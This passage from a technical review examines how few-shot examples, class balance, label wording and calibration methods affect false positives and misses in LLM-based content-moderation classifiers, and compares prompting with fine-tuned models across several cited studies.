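Half of the increase came from the label "rude". Together, the ten models wrongly labeled 523 posts "rude" when given prototypes and 1,247 when given similar examples. Llama 4's false positives for this label rose from 150 to 291, and a Mistral model's rose from 59 to 198. Gemma 3 had a similar problem with the label "sexual", with false positives rising from 30 to 176. Gemini 3.5 was far steadier, with between 4 and 23 false positives under each of the three methods.

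Majumdar and colleagues suspect that similar examples led several models to match surface features of words and images. The quotas may have made this worse, because every post, however innocent, came with the ten "rude" posts most similar to it. The nearest "rude" post might look like a holiday photo or a complaint about the weather, while a prototype of rudeness usually looks nothing like either.

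The safe examples could do little to correct this impression, because they all came from organisations' accounts. A casual post with a swear word in it was probably closer to a "rude" post than to a university's press release. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 also flagged 30.9% of the organisations' own posts when it received similar examples, even though the safe ones came from the same kind of account.

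Some of the violation labels were probably wrong too. They came from Bluesky's moderation service, and when Majumdar and colleagues checked 1,000 of its decisions, they judged about 16% of the posts safe. If the examples were mislabeled at the same rate, the researchers would have judged around 15 of the 90 violating ones safe.

The class balance was also extreme. Ten examples for each of nine violation labels and ten safe ones make a ratio of nine to one. The study's appendix implies that Gemini and GPT received all of them in one prompt. The open models couldn't handle so many images at once, so they judged each post in three separate calls:

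| Call | Violating examples | Safe examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (four labels) | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| Graphic content (two labels) | 20 | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| Hostile content (three labels) | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 |

A post was flagged if any of the three calls returned a violation verdict. This rule alone raises the chance of wrongly flagging a safe post. If each call wrongly flagged 5% of safe posts, independently of the others, the three together would wrongly flag about 14%.

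The nine-to-one ratio was the same under all three selection methods, so it can't by itself explain why similar examples did worse than prototypical ones. It may have raised the false-positive rate under all three, but Majumdar and colleagues didn't test other ratios. The ratio doesn't always cause heavy over-flagging, since Gemini flagged only 3.0% of the random posts when given prototypical examples, close to the true share of violations.

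These results fit with the other studies if the safe examples matter as much as the violating ones. Gnadt and colleagues retrieved the same number of tweets from each class, all from the same collection, and similar examples lowered the false-positive rate in three of their four models. An operator who uses retrieval therefore needs safe examples that look like the platform's ordinary posts, including rude-sounding ones that break no rule.

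Retrieval also costs more, because the system has to process a new set of examples for every post. Running Gemini on the whole benchmark cost $113 with prototypes and $494 with similar examples. When Gemini received examples, Google's own filter blocked 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated. Similar examples may have contributed to this, since Majumdar and colleagues suggest that examples chosen to resemble an explicit post may themselves be more explicit.

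### Leaving out a kind of violation

Examples also show a model which kinds of content the operator wants to catch. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when one kind is missing. They gave Mistral 64 random examples, half benign and half illicit, but left out one category, such as weapons or drugs. They then tested the model only on illicit items from that category. The table shows the share it missed for five of the twelve categories.

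| Category | No examples at all | Category left out | Category included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Fraud | 49% | 12% | 6% |
| Weapons | 34% | 21% | 6% |
| Money laundering | 15% | 24% | 9% |
| Illegal advertising services | 27% | 37% | 8% |

For drugs and fraud, examples of other illicit trades were almost as good as examples of the category itself. For money laundering and illegal advertising services, an incomplete set was worse than no examples. The model may have taken the examples as the full range of what counts as illicit, just as Liu's models treated the labels they saw as the only ones allowed. An operator who adds examples to catch one kind of violation should therefore check that the classifier still catches the others.

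For posts about groups of people, the examples can also match the target of the post. In their 2025 study of implicit hate speech, Kim and Lee first look for examples about the same group as the new post. If they find none, they use examples that share words with it. According to Gnadt and colleagues, this made models less likely to overreact to toxic-sounding words. Aguirre and colleagues had little success with examples about the same group, but they were comparing recall between groups, while Kim and Lee were trying to reduce over-flagging.

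Zhang and colleagues used examples to build personalised filters, which let users decide what to block. They tested the filters by having Llama-3.1-8B label texts "harmful" or "benign".

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that lets users block a new kind of content by adding a few examples of it to the prompt. The model caught more than 98% of toxic comments even when the prompt contained many examples of spam and negative reviews but none of toxicity. Adding one or two toxic examples helped mainly when the prompt had few other examples. The catch rate looks better than some of Wu and colleagues' results for missing categories, but Zhang and colleagues did not count how many benign comments the filter flagged by mistake. In a related test, giving the model several kinds of harm at once also made it flag more benign texts.

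To allow something, the user adds examples of it labelled "benign". One or two such examples were enough in a short prompt. As the number of ordinary spam and review examples grew, the filter went back to blocking toxic comments and needed at least four relabelled examples to allow them reliably. With eight relabelled examples and a rewritten definition, it let through about 99% of toxic comments, even when the prompt also contained 128 other examples. It also wrongly blocked fewer of the remaining benign texts, as one would expect from adding more "benign" labels.

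Users can also ask the filter to block posts like one they have just seen. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with altered copies of harmful texts. With one altered copy of a toxic text in the prompt, the model caught over 99% of the other copies, up from 93%, even when the alterations were heavy. For spam, adding four heavily altered copies lowered the share caught to below 90%, possibly because the copies differed so much from one another that they confused the model.

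### What the labels and reasons contribute

Even well-chosen examples can make a classifier worse if they lack labels. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral 32 examples with and without labels. Removing the labels raised the false-positive rate from 8% to 42%, and the model did worse than with no examples. On a platform with 9,700 safe posts, wrong flags would rise from about 780 to 4,070. An operator might make this mistake by pasting in posts "for context" without saying which break the rules.

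With two categories, the wording of the labels mattered mostly in short prompts. Wu and colleagues replaced "illicit" and "benign" with neutral symbols such as 0 and 1, or swapped the two words so that illicit adverts were labelled "benign". The original words clearly worked best with fewer than 16 examples, but the symbols and even the swapped words did about as well with 32 or more. Mistral had learned from the examples what each label stood for, much as the larger models did in Gao and Gao's experiment with swapped labels. This ability could make mislabelled examples more harmful in a long prompt, because the model relies more on the labels it is given. With 13 categories, meaningful words worked best at every prompt length.

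Adding a reason to each label had a much larger effect than changing where the examples came from. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, with 48 examples in each prompt. They expected examples from Mastodon to work better than examples from public datasets, but the Mastodon examples worked slightly worse. They then had another model, DeepSeek-V3, write a short reason for each example's label.

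| Examples | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 20% | 12% | 0.795 |
| Mastodon | 22% | 16% | 0.770 |
| Mastodon, with reasons | 2% | 20% | 0.875 |

Adding the reasons removed more than nine in ten false positives, but the model missed four more violations in every hundred. The new format also made Llama write a reason before its own verdict, so that step, rather than the content of the examples, may explain the improvement. Llama had flagged half of the test posts in an earlier run, so the sample had unusually many harmless posts that the model tends to get wrong. The reduction in false positives would probably be smaller on an ordinary feed.

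### How much a small test set can show

Searching for good examples means comparing many prompts on labelled posts, and the best-scoring prompt may score highest by luck. The 300 tweets in Gnadt and colleagues' search contained about 39 criminal ones. If a prompt's true recall is 74%, its measured recall on 39 tweets will typically be off by 7 points. If these errors were independent, the highest measured recall among 30 such prompts would be about 88%. The real exaggeration is smaller because every prompt classified the same tweets. The score from the search is still too high, so an operator needs to test the chosen examples on new posts to find out how good they are.

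Tuned prompts can do worse than expected on held-out tweets. Gemma-4 26B scored lower on them with its tuned class balance and order than with the default. Qwen, with balanced examples and the criminal tweets first, scored 0.704 in cross-validation, which tests each part of the labelled data in turn. With the same balance and order, it scored only 0.64 on the held-out tweets, though some of the drop may be because the examples there were random instead of similar.

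The estimated 75 criminal tweets in the held-out set are too few to settle which prompt is better. For a true recall *R* and *n* criminal tweets, the standard error of the measured recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{75}} \approx 0.051$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 10 points either way, so a measured recall of 74% is compatible with a true recall from 64% to 84%.

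Comparing two prompts on the same tweets is somewhat more precise, because only the tweets on which they disagree affect the comparison. But suppose one prompt catches eight criminal tweets that the other misses, and misses four that the other catches. Their recall differs by 5 points, yet two equally good prompts that disagreed on twelve tweets would have a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

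An operator would need about 300 violating posts to measure recall to within 5 percentage points. Finding that many in a random sample would mean labelling about 2,300 posts at the 13% prevalence of the German tweets, or about 10,000 on a platform where 3% of posts break the rules.

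## Can calibration remove the skew?

An operator can also keep the same examples and correct the model's probabilities afterwards. Researchers call this calibration, but they use the word for two different goals, and a method that achieves one can fail to achieve the other.

For Zhao and colleagues, calibrating a model means removing its lean towards one label, much as one zeroes a weighing scale before use. In statistics, a classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts, *n*:

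$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

A classifier that never flags anything can have a perfect ECE. Suppose 3% of a platform's posts are violations and a classifier gives every post a 3% probability of being one. It is 97% confident that each post is safe and is right 97% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Similarly, in *Safety-Flag*, the OLMo model that missed 54% of harmful items had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models (0.127). Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones.

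### Why temperature scaling leaves the verdicts alone

Temperature scaling is the standard remedy for overconfidence. It divides the raw scores of both label words by the same positive number *T*, which the operator fits on labelled data:

$$p_T(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}/T}}$$

Temperature scaling assumes that the model is overconfident by about the same factor on every item. With *T* = 2, a probability of 90% becomes 75%, and 60% becomes 55%. Dividing the raw scores by *T* doesn't change which label scores higher, so temperature scaling can't change a verdict between two labels when the threshold is 50%.

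Temperature scaling can change verdicts at thresholds other than 0.5. With *T* = 2, a post's score of 80% falls to 67%, so the post would get through at a threshold of 0.7. But the posts stay in the same order, and lowering the threshold to 0.6 restores almost exactly the old verdicts.

In *Safety-Flag*, fitting one temperature per model cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of six general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts, so a model that had wrongly flagged 85% of benign items still did. Asking the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10 also gave better-calibrated numbers than the label-word probabilities in every model, though on a much coarser scale.

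### Contextual calibration is a moved threshold

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, targets the lean itself. The operator keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the new post with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". Let *q* be the probability of "unsafe" for that input and *p* the probability for a real post. The method divides each label's probability by the one it had for "N/A", and the larger result wins. The classifier flags the post if

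$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Multiplying out gives *p* − *pq* > *q* − *pq*, which simplifies to *p* > *q*. So with two labels, contextual calibration moves the threshold from 0.5 to the score the model gives the input "N/A".

Suppose that, with the forum's prompt, the classifier assigns "unsafe" a probability of 70% for the input "N/A" and 60% for a real post. Dividing the post's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "unsafe" and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for "safe". Rescaled to add up to one, these become 39% and 61%, so a post that the classifier would have flagged now passes.

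The method divides every post's odds by the odds for "N/A". This reverses the effect of a skewed prompt in the Bayesian formula, where the ratio of violating to safe examples multiplies every post's odds. If "N/A" favours neither label, its odds reflect only the examples and the model's own bias toward one label. Dividing by those odds leaves *L*, the evidence in the post's text. One correction can therefore remove the effects of class balance, order and label words together, provided that they multiply every post's odds by the same factor.

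With one negative and one positive review in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, even though it has no content. Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's outputs over three such inputs to estimate the skew more reliably, then used the estimate to correct its predictions. With eight examples in the prompt, the correction raised the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. The 175-billion-parameter version was already at 95.6% and barely changed, ending at 95.3%. On the task with 14 topics, where adding a single example had made the smaller model less accurate, the correction raised its one-example accuracy from 25.9% to 61.6%.

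The choice of input mattered too. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with a correction based on the input "the" in place of a review, and 79.4% with one based on "the man."

Contextual calibration suits the film reviews because half of them were positive. It uses *L* alone as the odds, which treats both labels as equally common, as a balanced prompt does. On most platforms, violations make up less than half of the content, so the method would overstate their share.

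### Estimating the lean from real posts

"N/A" also contains none of the vocabulary that people use on a given platform, and that vocabulary can itself skew a classifier. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested this on the model GPT-J with a collection of tweets, nearly half of them hateful. The model favoured neither "hate" nor "neutral" when given random English words, but when the random words came from the tweets, 95% of its predictions were "hate".

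Their remedy, domain-context calibration, shuffles words from unlabelled posts into *M* random texts of average length and uses the mean score of these texts as the threshold:

$$q_{\text{domain}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{random text}_j)$$

This calibration method assumes that a random mix of words from a platform's posts still reflects the platform's general language but no longer favours either verdict. Twenty random texts made from 50 posts gave a stable estimate.

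Fei and colleagues tested both corrections on hateful, ironic and offensive tweets. The table gives the average macro F1, in per cent.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| | 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| | 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

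Domain-context calibration added 9 to 15 points in every row, while contextual calibration lowered the score in four of the six. On the hateful tweets, GPT-J labelled most inputs "hate" both before and after contextual calibration, so domain-context calibration probably raised the score there by reducing false positives.

An operator could also avoid the problem by choosing label words without such associations. Without calibration, GPT-J did better with the labels "X" and "Y" than with "hate" and "neutral", but the meaningful labels worked best after domain-context calibration.

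Batch calibration, which Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, proposed, uses whole posts instead of jumbled words. It takes the average score of a batch of *M* unlabelled posts and flags those that score higher:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{post}_i), \qquad \text{flag if } p > \bar{p}$$

This method requires no extra model calls, and about ten items were enough for a good estimate. On 13 general language tasks with one example per class, it raised the average accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered accuracy to 62.4%.

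Batch calibration treats the average post as neutral, which makes sense if about half of the posts are violations. On a real platform, the average post is safe. Suppose a classifier gives every violation a score of 90% and spreads the scores of safe posts evenly between 0 and 10%. At a threshold of 50%, it makes no mistakes. If 3% of the posts are violations, the average score is about 7.6%, and batch calibration moves the threshold there. The classifier then wrongly flags about 24% of the safe posts. If half of the posts were violations, the threshold would move to 47.5% and the classifier would still make no mistakes.

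Zhou and colleagues also describe a version with an adjustable strength *γ*, which they choose by trying values on labelled data. For two probabilities that add up to one, subtracting *γ* times the average gives the rule

$$\text{flag if } p > \tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\left(\bar{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With *γ* = 0 the threshold stays at 0.5, and with *γ* = 1 it moves to the average, so fitting *γ* indirectly fits the threshold. Fitting *γ* raised the average over the 13 tasks by one more point.

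### When every post has its own examples

All these methods apply the same correction to every post, which isn't enough when software retrieves new examples for each post. In the earlier example, retrieval put the gym joke at 50% and the veiled threat at 30%. Dividing each post's odds by the class ratio of its own examples would return the joke to 25% and the threat to 75%, so the threat would again rank higher.

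Tan and colleagues designed surprise calibration for this situation:

1. For each example in the prompt, the method records the probability that the model gave its label just before reading it. The surprise is minus the logarithm of that probability.
2. A small separate network reads the surprises in order and puts out an adjustment *a* for each label.
3. The method adds the adjustments to the log-probabilities for the new post.

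$$\log p_{\text{new}}(y) = \log p(y) + a_y \quad \text{(before rescaling)}$$

For two labels, this amounts to a separate threshold for every post. Tan and colleagues train the network on labelled items, assuming that the surprises are enough to predict how far the examples moved the model's baseline. The method needs no extra model calls in use, whereas the per-item version of contextual calibration they ran tripled the number of calls.

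One of the eight tasks, recognising spam among YouTube comments, was close to moderation. The prompt included three examples, chosen for the words they shared with the comment being classified. The table gives accuracy.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Contextual, for each comment | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Batch, one for all comments | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Batch, for each comment | 77.0% | 80.9% |
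| Surprise | 90.6% | 90.6% |

The corrections that estimated a new baseline for every comment clearly did harm, probably because they discard the evidence in the labels of similar comments. If a comment's three closest matches are all spam, "N/A" also gets a high spam score under that prompt, and dividing by this score cancels that evidence. Surprise calibration may keep more of the evidence because its network learns from labelled comments how much to correct. Tan and colleagues report only accuracy, so the method's effect on false positives is unknown.

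### Nine guard models without examples

The largest test of these corrections in moderation is a study of guard models by Liu and colleagues, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for nine models on twelve datasets. All nine models can judge replies, and six can also judge prompts. The study shows how the corrections behave when the labels mean "safe" and "unsafe", but not whether they repair a skew that examples cause, because the guard models received no examples in their prompts.

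The table shows the average ECE on prompts, in per cent, and the probability of "unsafe" for an input containing only a space. Liu and colleagues used this blank input for contextual calibration, so that probability is also the new threshold.

| Guard model | Blank input | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
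| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Defensive | 70.6% | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 46.9% | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Contextual calibration lowered the average error of five of the six models, by at most 2.9 points, but made WildGuard's much worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that it works well for judging prompts. But the averages overstate the benefit, because two of the seven prompt datasets contain only unsafe requests, and on those anything that makes a model more confident in "unsafe" lowers the error. Without these two datasets, contextual calibration helps only Llama Guard (from 19.7 to 17.8) and Aegis Defensive (from 19.7 to 15.2). It slightly raises the error of three other models and raises WildGuard's from 18.1 to 33.7.

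Batch calibration raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) of all six models. The increase was often largest when the batch was far from evenly split between safe and unsafe requests, as expected. On 100 requests that were all unsafe, WildGuard's ECE rose from 4.4 to 25.2. On real chatbot requests, of which only 13% were unsafe, Aegis Permissive's ECE rose from 8.2 to 27.9.

On replies, contextual calibration raised the calibration error of seven of the nine models. The error of MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them, rose from 11.4 to 33.3. Temperature scaling lowered the error of eight of the nine, even though Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperature on a dataset of prompts.

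### An empty message is harmless

Contextual calibration has a basic problem in moderation because it treats an input such as "N/A" as neutral. A film review that consists of "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, but a post that consists of "N/A" is safe, so an ideal classifier would give it a probability of "unsafe" close to zero. Contextual calibration would then move the threshold close to zero and flag posts even when they are very unlikely to be unsafe, which does more harm the better a model is at recognising empty messages as harmless.

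WildGuard comes close to this extreme. It gives the blank input a 99.5% probability of "safe", so its corrected threshold for "unsafe" is 0.5%. A request that WildGuard scores as 98% safe becomes 80% unsafe after the correction.

The results for single datasets fit this account. Llama Guard 2 rates the blank input 98.9% safe. Calibration lowered its ECE on both all-unsafe datasets (from 26.5 to 15.0 and from 30.3 to 14.8) but raised it from 13.7 to 39.4 on a dataset in which 69% of the prompts were safe. Aegis Defensive classifies the blank input as unsafe, so calibration raises its threshold for labeling a prompt unsafe. Its ECE fell from 30.2 to 15.6 on the mostly safe dataset and rose on both all-unsafe ones.

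The explanation is still an inference because Liu and colleagues report the corrections' effect on the ECE, but not on false positives or misses.

For replies, they suggest that a blank input gives a poor estimate of the lean when the model has to read both a request and an answer. In another experiment that supports this, they left the reply blank and changed only the request. A blank reply is harmless whatever the request was, yet the average probability of "safe" that Llama Guard 3 gave it was 63% after safe requests and 16% after unsafe ones. Zhou and colleagues found a related problem outside moderation, in a task about whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", a model may answer "yes" because they match. Contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%.

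An empty message isn't neutral, even when the prompt contains examples. If the model treats "N/A" as 20-to-1 evidence for "safe", contextual calibration makes every post's odds of "unsafe" 20 times too high, whatever the class balance. An operator might avoid this error by comparing the odds for "N/A" with and without the examples, which would cancel out the evidence in "N/A" and leave only the shift that the examples cause. This method would not correct the bias the model has without examples, and nobody seems to have tested it.

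### Tests on few-shot prompts

Recent tests on prompts with examples give little support to fixed corrections. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration methods on data that included hateful tweets. In one test, a Qwen model's score fell from 38.01 to 27.89 after both contextual and domain-context calibration, with no variation between runs. If about 61% of the tweets had one label and 39% the other, a classifier would get a macro F1 of 38.01 by always choosing the more common label and 27.89 by always choosing the less common one. The corrections apparently moved the threshold past all the scores, so the model went from giving every tweet one label to giving every tweet the other.

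Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) looked for such one-sided verdicts in a different field in *TriCalRAG*. They asked two models whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault, which half of the extracts did. They called a setting degenerate if the model reported faults in more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the extracts. They tested each kind of prompt on four datasets with both models, so each row covers eight settings.

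| Prompt | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

With fixed examples, contextual calibration repaired one of six degenerate settings and batch calibration repaired none on balance. Batch calibration puts the threshold at the average score, which doesn't guarantee an even split of verdicts. This is true even for evenly split data like this, where the method might be expected to do well. If 95 of 100 scores are near zero and five are near one, the average is about 0.05 and the classifier still flags only five items. Retrieving similar examples worked better than either correction, but adding contextual calibration to retrieval created two new failures.

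No published study seems to have deliberately skewed the class balance of a moderation prompt and then measured how calibration affects false positives and misses. None seems to have tested these corrections on reasoning models with few-shot moderation prompts, either. *Safety-Flag* comes closest to such a test. It measured an ECE of 0.109 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons before it answers, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version, but the prompts contained no examples. The corrections may do little for reasoning models, because their label-word probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 by the time they answer.

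### Setting the threshold on labelled posts

If contextual, domain-context and batch calibration only move a threshold, an operator with labelled posts can choose the threshold directly. The operator can then also account for prevalence and the harm each error does, which the three methods leave out.

Suppose a miss does as much harm as *k* wrong flags, and let *π* be the prevalence. Flagging is the better choice when the odds of a violation exceed 1/*k*. Since the true odds are *L* × *π*/(1 − *π*), the classifier should flag a post if

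$$L > \frac{1-\pi}{k\,\pi}$$

Contextual calibration with a truly neutral input flags a post if *L* > 1. The two rules agree only if *k* = (1 − *π*)/*π*, which is about 32 at a prevalence of 3%. Assuming the model weighs the evidence in each post correctly, the table shows the best threshold for a prompt under which a neutral input scores 70% "unsafe".

| One miss is as harmful as | Best threshold |
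|---|---|
| 1 wrong flag | 98.7% |
| 10 wrong flags | 88% |
| 32 wrong flags (contextual calibration) | 70% |
| 100 wrong flags | 43% |

An operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a wrong flag would flag too much with contextual calibration, even if "N/A" were neutral.

Real models don't weigh evidence so exactly, which is why labelled posts are a better guide than the formula. The operator fixes the prompt, draws posts at random from the platform, has people label them and records the model's score for each. The best threshold is then the one with the lowest total harm:

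$$k\,\pi \times \text{false-negative rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

This requires no assumption about what "N/A" means or how strongly the examples skew the classifier. It also works if the operator adds known violations to the sample, since *π* restores the real proportions. But violations that moderators have already found may be easier to recognise than the rest, so the estimated false-negative rate could be too low.

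Controlling false positives takes fewer labels than measuring misses, because safe posts are plentiful. To keep the false positive rate at about 2%, an operator can score 1,000 safe posts and set the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points.

The threshold is specific to one prompt, because new examples, a new order or a new model version can shift the scores. After any such change, the operator has to score the labelled posts again but can reuse the labels. Contextual calibration needs no labels and only a few model calls after each change. It could still help the operator check the threshold. If the score for "N/A" jumps after an edit to the examples, the old threshold probably no longer fits.

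### What no threshold can repair

Moving the threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks posts wrongly. Gundem and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class model that is right only 30% of the time. Moving its threshold can raise its accuracy to 50% at most, which is no better than guessing, because most of the higher scores belong to the wrong class.

Their own method, supervised calibration, can also stretch or reverse the scale. For two labels it replaces the log-odds *m* with

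$$m_{\text{new}} = w\,m + b$$

Contextual calibration is the case with *w* = 1, and temperature scaling is the case with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1/*T*. The order of the posts stays the same as long as *w* is positive. A negative *w* reverses the order, which, combined with a shift, brings the model in the illustration to 80%.

The method trains on the prompt's own examples. It leaves some out, has the model classify them using the rest, and fits *w* and *b* to the results. In a test that used eight examples to sort film reviews into five grades, it raised Qwen's accuracy from about 25% to 44%. But a moderation classifier that ranks posts backwards has a more serious problem than skewed examples, and eight examples are weak evidence for reversing all its decisions. Gundem and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the result close to the model's original scores.

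Even a flexible correction can't restore a distinction missing from the scores. If an insult and a joke both get 60%, any formula that uses only the score must treat them alike. Retrieved examples can create such ties, and so can a prompt that doesn't make clear what the rule allows and what it prohibits.

All of these corrections also need the probabilities of the label words. If the interface doesn't provide them, an operator can set a coarse threshold on the model's stated confidence or on its repeated answers. Changing the class balance of the examples is another rough control. In three of Gnadt and colleagues' four models, it had much the same effect as moving a threshold, so an operator could test several mixes of violating and safe examples on labelled posts and keep the one with the least harmful errors.

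## Do fine-tuned classifiers or written policies avoid the problem?

An operator can also leave examples out of the prompt, either by training the model on labelled posts beforehand or by writing rules detailed enough that the model needs no examples.

Fine-tuning uses labelled posts to adjust the model's weights so that the correct label word becomes more probable, instead of putting those posts in the prompt as examples. The order of the training posts may have some influence, but it is fixed once training ends. The same model then classifies every new post, with no examples in the prompt.

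The first two studies below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each large weight matrix *W* as it is and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank *r* of 16, *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The constant *α* sets the strength of the correction.

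### The training mix sets the operating point

The balance of the examples still matters after fine-tuning. For a post whose text gives no evidence either way, a model minimises its training loss by predicting the share of violations in the training data. The odds formula therefore still applies, but *v* and *s* are now counts of training posts.

Gnadt and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-4 E4B on about 2,450 of their German tweets at a time, roughly 320 of them criminal. The tuned model received the six legal questions and no examples. The table compares it with the best prompted versions of the same model and of the larger Gemma-4 26B. The error rates again assume a prevalence of 13%. The distance between the two bell curves, *d*, measures how well a model separates the classes.

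| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B, prompted | 0.341 | 0.622 | 0.659 | 18% | 38% | 1.2 |
| E4B, tuned | 0.702 | 0.431 | 0.741 | 3% | 57% | 1.7 |
| 26B, prompted | 0.445 | 0.740 | 0.733 | 14% | 26% | 1.7 |

Tuning made the small model a much better classifier, but it differs from the prompted 26B model mostly in its operating point, the balance it strikes between missing criminal tweets and flagging harmless ones. If the bell curves describe it well, lowering its threshold until it caught 74% of the criminal tweets would raise its false-positive rate to about 13%, almost the same as the larger model's. The two models also had similar macro F1 scores on the held-out tweets (0.74 and 0.72).

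The tuned model's caution is consistent with its training data. With 13% criminal tweets, a Bayesian learner would flag a tweet only if the evidence favored "criminal" by at least 0.87/0.13, or 6.7 to 1. At the tuned model's *d*, such a learner would catch 42% of the criminal tweets and wrongly flag 2.5% of the others. The tuned model caught 43% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. An equally skilled model trained on equal numbers of both classes would catch about 81% and wrongly flag 19%. This is only one model, but its threshold fits the formula far better than those of the few-shot prompts did.

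Gnadt and colleagues consider the tuned model less suitable for triage because it misses more than half of the criminal tweets. It misses that many at its default threshold, but an operator who runs the model can read the probabilities of its label words and set a different one, though the study did not try this.

### How many labels does fine-tuning need?

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on illicit adverts, using Mistral-7B for both. For each amount of data, the table shows results from whichever of three training lengths gave the highest F1.

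| Method | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 examples in the prompt | 7.3% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
| 200 examples in the prompt | 5.8% | 5.3% | 3.2 |
| Tuned on 280 items | 30.1% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Tuned on 560 items | 27.0% | 1.1% | 2.9 |
| Tuned on 1,120 items | 15.7% | 1.3% | 3.2 |
| Tuned on 2,240 items | 12.7% | 1.5% | 3.3 |
| Tuned on 4,480 items | 8.2% | 1.2% | 3.7 |

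The prompt with 200 examples has an F1 score of 0.943, close to the best tuned model's 0.952. Wu and colleagues therefore say that prompting needs 22 times fewer labelled examples. But they chose the 200 examples for each item by semantic similarity, so the operator needs a larger labelled library to search. If that library was the full training set, both methods relied on the same 4,480 labels, though the prompt showed the model only 200 of them at a time.

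The tuned models all flag too much. Evenly split training data should have led to similar rates of false positives and misses, yet the model tuned on 280 items wrongly flagged 71% of benign items after one pass through the data and 30% after three. The training was probably too short for so few items. With 4,480 items, however, a third pass raised the false-positive rate from 8.2% to 15.6%, while misses barely changed. An operator who fine-tunes a model doesn't have to worry about the order of examples but does have to choose when to stop training.

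Part of the over-flagging again comes from a misplaced threshold. Judging by *d*, the model tuned on 1,120 items separates the classes about as well as the 200-example prompt. If the tuned models' thresholds were raised to match the prompt's false-positive rate of 5.8%, the model tuned on 1,120 items would miss about 5% of illicit items, and the model tuned on 4,480 would miss about 2%. These estimates are rough because the test set contained only 560 illicit items, and the best tuned model missed six or seven of them.

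Without such an adjustment, the better choice depends on how common violations are. Among 10,000 posts of which 3% are violations, the best tuned model would catch about 12 more violations than the 200-example prompt but wrongly flag about 233 more safe posts, or about 19 extra wrong flags for each additional violation caught. On the test set, where half the posts are violations, the same error rates give fewer than one extra wrong flag for each additional violation caught.

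The tuned model also lost its advantage on the harder task of sorting items into 13 categories, where a prompt with 64 retrieved examples beat a model tuned on all 5,200 training items (400 per category).

### When violations are rare in the training data

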